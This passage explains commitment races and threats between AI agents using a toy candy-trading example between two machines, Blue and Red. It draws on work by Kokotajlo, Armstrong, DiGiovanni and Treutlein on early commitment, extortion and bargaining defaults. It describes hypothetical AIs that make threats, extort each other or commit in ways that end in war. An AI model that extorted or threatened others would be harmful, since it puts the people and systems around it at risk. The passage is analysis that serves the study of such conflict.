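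Committing gains Blue 60 candies if Red is flexible and loses it only 20 if Red commits too. So if Blue treats Red's decision as independent of its own, it should commit unless it thinks Red is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. Twins don't face this temptation, because a harsh Blue can expect a harsh Red. The danger is greater for machines that can predict each other but whose differences weaken the link between their decisions.

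*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race of this kind between agents that choose only by expected consequences. Being first means committing before learning about the other's commitment, not committing at an earlier time. If Blue studies Red and finds that Red has committed to harsh terms, the best Blue can do is give in. Each machine may therefore prefer to commit before it has thought carefully about the other.

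Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents could make this mistake, because the pressure to commit early could make them decide before they are wise enough to avoid it. In one of his examples, two artificial intelligences each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war. He claims only that this is possible, not that it is the most likely outcome.

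*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This keeps Blue from giving in to a commitment it discovers by simulating Red, but both machines could still choose incompatible terms. The post's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and revised the claim to say that the solution might still keep a small conflict between demands from turning into a disaster. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

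### Threats

The same ability to commit also lets a machine make threats. In the basic example, Red has nothing to threaten Blue with, because Red's world already has no blue candy if Red doesn't trade. Armstrong points out that this kind of extortion works only against goals that someone else can set back.

Suppose Red's world already contains 100 blue candies, and destroying them would use up enough material to make 10 red ones. If the machines don't interact, there are 200 blue candies and 100 red ones in total. Red threatens to destroy the blue candies in its world unless Blue spends half its material on red ones. If Blue agrees, there are 150 blue and 250 red. If Blue refuses and Red carries out the threat, there are 100 blue and 90 red.

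If Red is certain to carry out the threat, Blue gets 50 more candies by giving in. But a Red that foresees a refusal, like the blackmailer who can predict his victim, has no reason to make the threat, because destroying the candies would leave it with 10 fewer. Against this Red, a Blue that refuses all such demands therefore has 200 candies, compared with 150 for a Blue that gives in.

This defence assumes that Red decides whether to threaten by predicting Blue's answer. Red might instead commit to threatening Blue whatever answer it predicts, and to destroying if Blue refuses, in the hope that Blue will predict this and give in. If Blue has committed to refusing no matter what Red does, both lose. With these numbers, refusing is the better policy if fewer than half of the possible Reds would make this commitment.

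Blue also needs to tell a threat from an offer. Suppose that melting down the 100 blue candies would give Red enough material for 10 *more* red ones. Red would then melt them even if it had never heard of Blue. Red's proposal is the same as before, but now Blue would be giving up 50 candies to save 100 that would otherwise be lost, so refusing on principle would leave Blue worse off.

This suggests asking what Red would do if it were certain that Blue would refuse. If Red would then leave the candies alone, the proposal is a threat. But ordinary haggling also counts as a threat under this test. Red may insist on spending only 0.7 of its material on blue because it expects Blue to accept. If it were certain that Blue would refuse, it might offer 5/6 instead, so Blue would benefit from being known to refuse. Yet most people would call Red's demand hard bargaining rather than extortion.

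Armstrong (2016), in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, traces the difficulty to the default, which is what would happen if nobody made a proposal. A threat counts as extortion if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default, but people often disagree about what the default is. For example, a photographer who follows an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures seems to be a blackmailer. But if the couple happened to be in the background of a picture the photographer wanted to publish anyway, a fee for not publishing it might be reasonable.

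Doing nothing isn't always the default either. A discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gives the example of someone who will save a drowning child only for $1,000. This looks like blackmail because people expect a bystander to help. Similarly, if Blue considers a full swap normal, it can see any smaller offer from Red as a threat to withhold candy, while Red can see the same offer as generous if it considers keeping its candy normal.

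This dispute also affects bargaining rules, because they measure gains from a default. In 1953, Nash proposed a version of his solution in which each player chooses what it will do if the talks fail, in order to get a better deal. Treutlein shows that this version can leave a player worse off than if both had pursued their own goals. He doubts that rational agents should give in to such threats, and expects threats to matter even less between separate worlds than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the choice of default open. People can often settle on a default based on law, custom or past dealings. Blue and Red have never dealt with each other, so each has to work out which default the other would consider normal.
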